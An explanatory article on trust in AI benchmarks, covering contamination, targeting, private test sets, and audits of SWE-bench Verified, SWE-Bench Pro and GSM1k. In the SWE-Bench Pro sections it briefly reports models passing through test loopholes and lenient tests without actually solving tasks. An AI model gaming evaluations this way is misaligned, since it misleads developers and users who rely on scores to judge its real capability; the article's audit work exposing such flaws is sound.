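# Secrecy, standard methods and later audit in AI benchmarks

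## What secrecy, a common method and later checking each protect

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI benchmark as a set of test data plus a metric, which researchers share so that they can compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general and professional knowledge. An *item* is one question or task together with its answer key or scoring test. A program called the *harness* gives the items to the model, sets its tools and time limits, and collects and marks the answers. The score is usually the share of items that the model got right.

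Many people outside the AI laboratories now act on benchmark scores. Developers quote the scores when they release and market a model, and Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, note that the scores shape the opinions of clients and investors. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk and in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust. Yet NIST wrote in the same document that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

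A leaderboard typically shows a model's name and a score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to an exam in which two students both score 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. No one could tell from the score alone which student had seen the key. A score is easier to trust if the developer did not know the questions beforehand, every model took the test in the same way, and outsiders can check the result afterwards, but these conditions interfere with one another.

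### Contamination and targeting

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, have got into a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and benchmark authors often take their questions from the same place. Bansal and Maini cite MATH, which draws on American maths contests available on the web, and MMLU, which draws on practice tests for the US medical licensing exam, among other sources. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded copies of test items lifted a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) to the level of GPT-4. Filters that look for overlapping strings of words would have missed those copies.

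*Targeting* means tuning a model or its settings to a known test, which a developer can do without seeing any of the test's items. For example, a developer who knows that a test consists of four-option multiple-choice questions can train on a hundred thousand others in that format. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory.

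The best evidence that practising a test's format differs from memorizing its items comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The researchers compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant material, such as multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models had shown no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but they pulled ahead when the researchers rewrote these in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice with the format would explain that change, while memory of particular items would not. The models are now old, so the sizes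 of the gaps are out of date, but the mechanism presumably still applies.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this sort of training as malpractice. It is useful to a hospital that wants a model to answer multiple-choice medical questions. It becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of medical knowledge or of reasoning in general.

For contamination, some simple arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a model can truly solve 60% of items of this kind, but has memorised the answers to 100 of them. It gets those 100 right. Of the other 900 it solves 60%, which is 540. The total is 640, so the model scores 64%. In general, if a model truly solves a share *p* and has memorised a share *m*, then

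score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

and the inflation is *m* × (1 − *p*), here 0.1 × 0.4, or four points.

This assumes that the memorised items are of average difficulty for the model. If it would have solved all 100 of them anyway, the score stays at 60%, and if it would have failed them all, the score rises to 70%. The four extra points would put this model above a rival that solves 62% and has memorised nothing. Weaker models gain more from memorisation. Memorising a tenth of the items adds eight points for a model that truly solves 20%, but only one point for a model that truly solves 90%. Nobody can work out the true solve rate from the score alone, because a model that truly solves 55% and has memorised a fifth of the items also scores 64%, as does one that truly solves 64% and has memorised nothing.

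### Validity, comparability and auditability

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) names three properties that an evaluation should protect. A score has *validity* if it reflects capability rather than exposure to the test's items or loopholes. Scores have *comparability* if evaluators measured them under the same constraints. An evaluation has *auditability* if the community can later inspect what happened.

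Secrecy protects validity because a developer cannot train on items that nobody outside has seen. Usually the benchmark's owner runs the models on a *private test set*, whose items it never publishes. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the precaution each gets around, and argue that a private test set stops only the first, the direct leak of items. Someone might write a secret test of clinical genomics from published case reports, for instance, but the model may well have been trained on those reports. If a question asks for a prediction and the model's training data runs past the event, the model can recall what happened. A model may have learned a question's template so well that a new instance poses no challenge. A model with access to the web may also look up the answer during the test.

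A common method keeps scores comparable. Small choices, such as the order of the worked examples in a prompt, can change a score, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) criticizes benchmark suites for using different scoring rules and ad hoc scripts. If each developer runs the test in-house with its own settings, a difference between two scores may come from the settings. Testing every model with the same harness rules this out.

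Not every part of an evaluation needs to be identical for every model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include the US, the UK and the EU, says that answers should always be marked by the same criteria. Whether they should be produced in the same way depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. A strict common method can therefore treat all models alike and still underrate some of them. Evaluators should at least state how much effort they put into getting good answers out of a model. Two outside coders who reviewed 41 documents for Angulo and colleagues found such a statement in only 13% of them, though the coders disagreed often enough that the figure is rough.

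How well outsiders can audit a benchmark run depends on what is kept afterward. In a *post-hoc audit*, they check the items, code, logs and results after scoring. In a *replication*, they independently rerun the evaluation to see whether they get the same score. To make both possible, the network's guide recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the company that served it, the code version and all the settings. Practice has lagged well behind this advice. Eriksson and colleagues report a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts to replicate the results.

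An audit can also catch mistakes by the benchmark's owner, which secrecy and a common harness don't address because they constrain the developer. Cruz and Aji describe a case in which researchers corrected the faulty items in GSM8K. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but on the corrected one Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The faulty items had masked this difference, and the researchers could find them because the items were public.

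### How the three get in each other's way

The clearest conflict is between secrecy and later checking, because outsiders cannot find errors in an answer key they cannot see. Bansal and Maini point out that the community can reproduce the results and improve the questions when test sets are open. If the test set is hidden, the community has to trust its owner, who may have a conflict of interest, since some companies sell training data to the developers whose models they rank.

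Bansal and Maini tried to measure how much this could matter even if everyone behaves well. They simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o in place of one company's expert annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the other's. They trained one copy of a small model on each company's answers, then had both companies judge the two copies on about 800 questions. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, choosing the copy trained on its own answers by 407 to 396. Claude chose its own by 489 to 314. There was no neutral judge, so Claude's copy may have been better, and language models are an imperfect substitute for human experts. Still, the size of the winner's lead depended heavily on the judge, and a private leaderboard can hide that.

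Publishing the items fixes this, but it also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe two opposing camps. One wants everything open and would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. For the other, reproducibility matters less than keeping the test clean.

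Secrecy also conflicts with a common method, because using the same harness on every model means sending the secret items to some of the developers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and an evaluator can download these and run the test on its own computers. Other models are closed, and outsiders can only query them through an *endpoint*, an online service that the developer operates. The endpoint receives the full text of every question, and the developer can store it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with exams for humans, who have limited memories and are unlikely to pass on much of what they saw.

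The evaluator can ask the developer not to log the benchmark questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that contracts and no-logging policies have long been used for this, but that they rely on trust and could fail by accident. The evaluator could instead ask for the model's weights, but developers rarely agree because the weights are expensive, commercially valuable and potentially dangerous. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unprotected weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

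Closed models can also make results hard to check later, even when evaluators follow the common method. The harness controls what goes into an endpoint, but not what happens behind it. Cruz and Aji warn that the operator may change the model or route requests through undisclosed components, sometimes without meaning to. If an outsider repeats the run in six months and gets a different score, it may be hard to tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed. An evaluator could avoid this by testing only models with published weights, but this would leave out many of the models people most want to compare. Cruz and Aji would include both kinds and report them separately, as results with different levels of assurance.

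In a new American programme, described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unreleased data with common metrics and publishes the scores. This provides secrecy and a common method, but the public has to rely largely on NIST's word for the quality of the data. The programme is also small so far, with three tests and results from one model at its launch in July, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Cruz and Aji say that no existing format consistently combines all three properties.

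### What is hidden, from whom, and until when

A benchmark's owner can keep some parts of it secret and publish others. Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's *content* from its *design*. The content is the items, the answer keys and the scoring rules, including the formula that combines many marks into one score. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. An owner could announce that a test measures skill at finding errors in contracts, publish a study comparing its scores with lawyers' performance, and keep every contract in it hidden. Truong and colleagues favour roughly this arrangement. Outsiders could then dispute whether the test measures the right thing, but they could not check whether the answer key is correct.

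Owners can also hide test data from some people and not from others. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes fully public datasets, datasets published without their answers, private datasets that researchers can get access to, and proprietary datasets that the owner does not normally share. The risk of contamination depends on whether the people who train models can see the data. A test set that the public has never seen is only *semi-private* if it has gone through several companies' endpoints, because those companies may have kept copies.

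Finally, secrecy can be temporary. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad keep the problems secret until the contest is over, and after that anyone can study them. An AI benchmark could likewise keep its items secret until scoring is finished, then release them for audit. The released items cannot be reused, so the owner has to write new ones of similar difficulty for the next round.

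## How outsiders audited SWE-bench Verified, a public test

Almost everything in SWE-bench Verified is public. Anyone can download its 500 programming tasks, the correct solutions and the tests that mark the answers. For about eighteen months, developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to stop too, although it had helped to make the benchmark. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of the tests rejected correct answers and that the leading models had seen some of the solutions in training.

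### From a bug report to a score

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. People report bugs or request features in open-source projects by posting *issues*. A programmer then submits a fix, usually with *unit tests*, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 such issues from 12 Python projects.

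The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The harness applies the patch and runs the project's tests. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after it, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

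These tests are hidden only in the sense that the model cannot see them while it works. The tests and the original fix have been on GitHub since the project accepted them, and a developer may well have trained a model on both.

Another difficulty is that programmers write unit tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue said that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the test, a fix had to warn that the setting was being phased out, using the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

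To filter out such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three people labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench took 500 of the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI also published all the labels so that outsiders could see how reviewers had judged each task. It warned that training data taken from the internet probably already included the tasks.

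### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

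The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks reviewed, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the task description didn't specify. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make a diagram generator take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails immediately with an import error.

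One example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A programmer had fixed three bugs in one function with a single set of changes. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason to fail, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because this audit did not cover the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 5 to 10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

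Choosing tasks this way also misses almost all tests that are too lenient, because models pass them and the tasks rarely appear in a sample of failures. The audit was therefore good at finding faults that lowered scores but poor at finding ones that raised them.

### Signs that the models had seen the answers

The best models were already scoring close to 83.6%, which would be the maximum if the 82 faulty tasks were all impossible. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. One was from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for this task require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. When GPT-5.2 solved it, its written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, so it could pass a test that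 a programmer new to Django would probably have failed.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. For every task in the benchmark, it used GPT-5 to prompt three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the original fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out any memorised content. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer, and OpenAI's staff read the examples it published.

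All three models gave themselves away on at least one task:

- GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of a Django issue, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that a programmer had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library. It also reproduced the four lines of code in question and quoted the comment above them word for word.
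- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's ID. It gave details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, since nobody can work out a bug fix from an ID. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the fragment contains most of the answer, so a competent programmer might have written the same line. However, the original fix also handles a missing password, a case that isn't in the fragment.

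These examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI gave no count. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar probe on four models, using human judges. They found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for each model, and recall of the actual patch or tests in more than 18%. Even so, a model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out without having seen it.

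OpenAI was not a neutral auditor, since it had helped build the benchmark and its models were competing for the top score. Its individual examples can still be checked because the tasks are public, so anyone can open the pylint task and see which function the test imports. The total of 82 is harder to check because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its finding but not its verdict on each task, though it had published such verdicts in 2024.

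Publication helped to contaminate SWE-bench Verified, but it also let people find the faults. Secrecy would not necessarily have prevented the contamination, because the fixes, discussions and release notes were on the internet before anyone made a benchmark out of them. If OpenAI had kept its list of 500 tasks secret, GPT-5.2 could still have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes, and far fewer people could have noticed that the tests were unfair.

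OpenAI recommended using measures such as passwords and *canary strings* to better protect published items. Canary strings are distinctive pieces of text that help developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. OpenAI also called for more privately written tasks. In the meantime, it advised developers to report scores on another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its hidden parts

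Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. It has the same format as SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks are harder and cover several programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who can see the tasks | Scores in the 2025 paper |
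|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale AI, and developers whose endpoints received them | Yes |

The open-source projects all have *copyleft* licences, which let people reuse the code only if they release what they build from it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, though it is as easy to download as any other. When OpenAI probed models for memorised answers on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole fix. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it nevertheless attached a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

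The non-public parts ought to help detect memorisation, because a model that does far better on public tasks than on hidden ones of the same difficulty has probably memorised some of the public ones. In the results of Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and only 15.7% of the commercial ones. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, and they may be right, but outsiders cannot inspect the code to check. The run's settings also affect scores a great deal. With a limit of $2 per task, GPT-5 solved only 25.9% of the public tasks. The held-out part would make a fairer comparison, because Scale AI built it to resemble the public part. Scale AI was saving it for future checks of this kind.

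### What later audits found in SWE-Bench Pro

The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

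Some tests were again too strict, and some instructions again left out requirements. Other tasks had misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one where the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test requires two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an error in a project called flipt. Its "is not one of" check did the opposite of what it should, and the project's tests had the same mistake. The benchmark copied those tests, so for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, it accepts only "false", although the right answer is "true".

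This time the audit also caught tests that were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lenient tests probably account for some of these passes. In other cases, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or learned it elsewhere.

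Other groups have checked the public tasks too. Datacurve took 30 tasks at random and had an AI judge assess the models' patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve has a rival benchmark, so it had an interest in this result, and the judge may have made mistakes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which needed reliable tests for a different purpose, kept only 461 of the 731 tasks after an AI audit with manual review.

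The most thorough check came from the benchmark's owner, Scale AI, which released a corrected version of the public part with another AI company, Reflection AI, in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes. The companies repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66%. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the repairs dealt with the grading set-up or the computing environment, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests and sometimes ran out of memory, and 15 repairs fixed no defect at all. But 141 tasks, or 19%, had tests that required something the instructions never stated.

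Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the original fix. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task about listing the applications on a Mac, models had reported the name "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No model had solved the task before the team added an instruction to drop the ending. With that change, all five systems it compared solved it. The team also closed loopholes that had let models pass without solving the task.

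Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four. This suggests that faults in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures. The models may still be solving tasks from memory rather than by skill, because the original fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues say their precautions cannot rule out memorisation.

### What users of SWE-Bench Pro can check

Anyone can read the public tasks, dispute a test or run a model again. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, ran models again, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how it used the same set-up for every model to make the comparison fair. Independent runs help guard against exaggerated scores, especially because laboratories often run these benchmarks with their own harnesses. They don't help with bad tests, though, because a test that wrongly rejects a patch will reject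 the same patch in a second run, and the two scores will agree.

Users cannot inspect the training data of closed models, so they must infer contamination from what the models can recite. They also cannot examine the 1,134 tasks in the held-out and commercial parts. Scale AI turned code changes into tasks in much the same way for all three parts, so the hidden tasks presumably have similar faults. OpenAI's audit and the corrected version covered only the public tasks. If 30% of the commercial tasks are broken as well, the low scores on that part are weaker evidence of the difficulty of company code than they seem.

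### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every score should come with a record of how people have checked the benchmark. The record would cover how reviewers examined the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the owner did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would also include a second score on those alone.

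The second score could change a ranking. Suppose models A and B each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 80%. Of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, A solves 5 and B solves 35, perhaps because B memorized the original fixes. On the remaining 418 tasks, A scores 94.5% and B scores 87.3%. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for real models without repeating the audit, because OpenAI has not said which 82 tasks it found faulty.

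Some benchmark owners already do part of what Ganhotra wants. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes audit reports on single tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work in a command-line window. Each report covers the defect, the evidence and, where possible, a proposed repair for the maintainers to review. The accepted repairs went into version 2.1. But repairs make scores harder to compare over time, since 80% on the old SWE-Bench Pro is not equivalent to 80% on the corrected one. Dan and colleagues therefore advise owners to number their versions and release all the grades.

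Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its own benchmark, Expert-SWE, without saying what was in it or how anyone had vetted it. With an audit trail, readers would at least know what OpenAI had checked. They would still have to trust its account of the results, since they could not inspect the tasks for problems like the one with `get_annotation`.

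## What fresh or hidden questions change in the scores

OpenAI's audit showed that leading models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, but it did not show how many points this had added to their scores. Researchers can estimate the effect by writing new questions that closely resemble the public ones and testing the same models on both sets. If the new questions are equally hard, a model that does worse on them probably got part of its public score from having seen the test. Researchers can also train their own models with a known number of copies of a test in the training data.

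### GSM1k, a hidden twin of a public test

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in 2021. Three years later Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Human writers, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the company dropped it if the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems were left. Scale AI discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

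Zhang and colleagues then checked whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. The participants picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. The researchers also ran two models whose training data was older than GSM8K and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. This check is weak because such models could hardly solve any of the problems, and the largest version of GPT-2 got less than 1% right on either set.

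The table gives results for some of the models, all of them now obsolete. The last column comes from a second run with a different prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
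| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. The first version of the paper put it at 13, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) still quotes the older figure. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

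The pattern across model families in this table is more reliable than any single row. For a model that solves three quarters of the problems, a gap of up to about 3.5 points could easily be chance. The prompt also matters a lot. With the first prompt, DeepSeek-Math 7B scored only about 20% on each set, and did about 3 points better on the new problems (GSM1k) than on GSM8K. With the second, it scored 76% on GSM8K and 70% on GSM1k. Its scores with the first prompt were probably so low because many of its answers were in a format that the harness did not recognise.

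A small gap does not prove that a model's training data was clean. Under the formula given earlier, memorising a share *m* of the items adds *m* × (1 − *p*) to the score of a model that truly solves a share *p*. Yi-6B-Chat truly solved about 36%, so memorising an eighth of GSM8K would explain its 8-point gap. GPT-4o truly solved about 93%, so it could have memorised a fifth of the test and gained only 1.4 points, too little for this experiment to detect. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that a model can show no gap even if its training data included test items. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and they think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test.

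Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps and a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a high probability and almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

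A twin test detects only part of this kind of targeting. GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K, so practice with thousands of similar problems should raise scores on both tests and change the gap between them little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced a 19-point advantage to such practice, and most of it would probably have remained on fresh problems in the same style.

GSM1k was also only semi-private, since Scale AI had to send the problems to the endpoints of closed models. The company held back some finished problems from the set to use if the rest leaked. It promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three openly available models of different origins reached 95%.

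### Adding copies of a test to the training data

With GSM1k, researchers had to infer what was in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled it by training dozens of models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and without contamination they solved almost none of the problems.

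Up to ten copies of the test barely changed the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores rose sharply to nearly the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero regardless of the number of copies. The models had memorized solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to other problems. A larger model may carry over more from one wording to another, as in the experiment with reworded copies that Angulo and colleagues cite.

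This experiment doesn't establish 100 copies as a safety threshold for large models. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so 100 copies come to 140 million tokens. That is about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, it would be about 0.001%. The share seems to matter as well as the count, because the copies had less effect when Schaeffer and colleagues trained the models for longer on fresh text. But a large model can memorise from fewer repetitions than a small one. These two effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from this experiment which is stronger at the scale of today's leading models.

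Contamination also showed up in a more sensitive measure before it affected the scores. This measure, the *loss*, is low when a model gives a high probability to the official solutions, token by token. For each number of copies *R*, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss as training compute *C* increased:

loss = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) × *C*^(−*α*(*R*))

The second term shrinks as compute grows, so *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. For clean training data, the floor was 3.59. Adding one copy of the test to the data took almost every model below 3.59, and adding 316 copies lowered the floor itself to 0.03. This implies that one copy helped more than unlimited compute on clean data would, if the curve for these very small models can be extended to infinite compute. One copy still did not enable the models to solve problems.

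Memorised solutions were fragile. A model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A recited solution can fail at any token, so long ones suffer more. With a constant 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, a model would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice the chance wasn't constant. Heavily contaminated models' predictions became more confident as a solution went on, and at low temperatures these models could recite even long solutions.

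An evaluator with a public test could therefore rerun it at a higher temperature and treat a steep fall in the score as a warning. It is less clear how well this would work on a model that both remembers the test and can do the maths, because Schaeffer and colleagues' models could only remember the test. Later training can also hide the evidence. When the researchers trained the models further on MATH's separate practice problems, the loss on the test fell for lightly contaminated models and rose for heavily contaminated ones, which had begun to forget the test.

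The same project found an error in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which many researchers use. The harness was giving MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. The developers corrected this, but scores computed with this scoring method before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. All the harness's users had the same fault, and outsiders could find it because both the code and the reference solutions were public.

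### Do hidden tests stay useful for longer?

Benchmark owners often hope that secrecy will also stop a test from wearing out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are near the highest level anyone has observed. Their index uses the top score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of items *n*:

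SE = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

SE is a standard error, an estimate of how far the gap between two scores could vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, and close to 0 when it is large. For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. The standard error is 0.034, *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation.

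The usual formula for the standard error divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* instead, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. MATH-500 is then treated as if it had 22 items. With the full 500, its index would be 0.14, which they class as low. They tested this choice and found that the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The formula also gives larger tests a lower index for the same scores, so it is less surprising that test size was one of their two strongest predictors of saturation. The other was age, though the rise in saturation with age was not statistically significant when they examined it separately.

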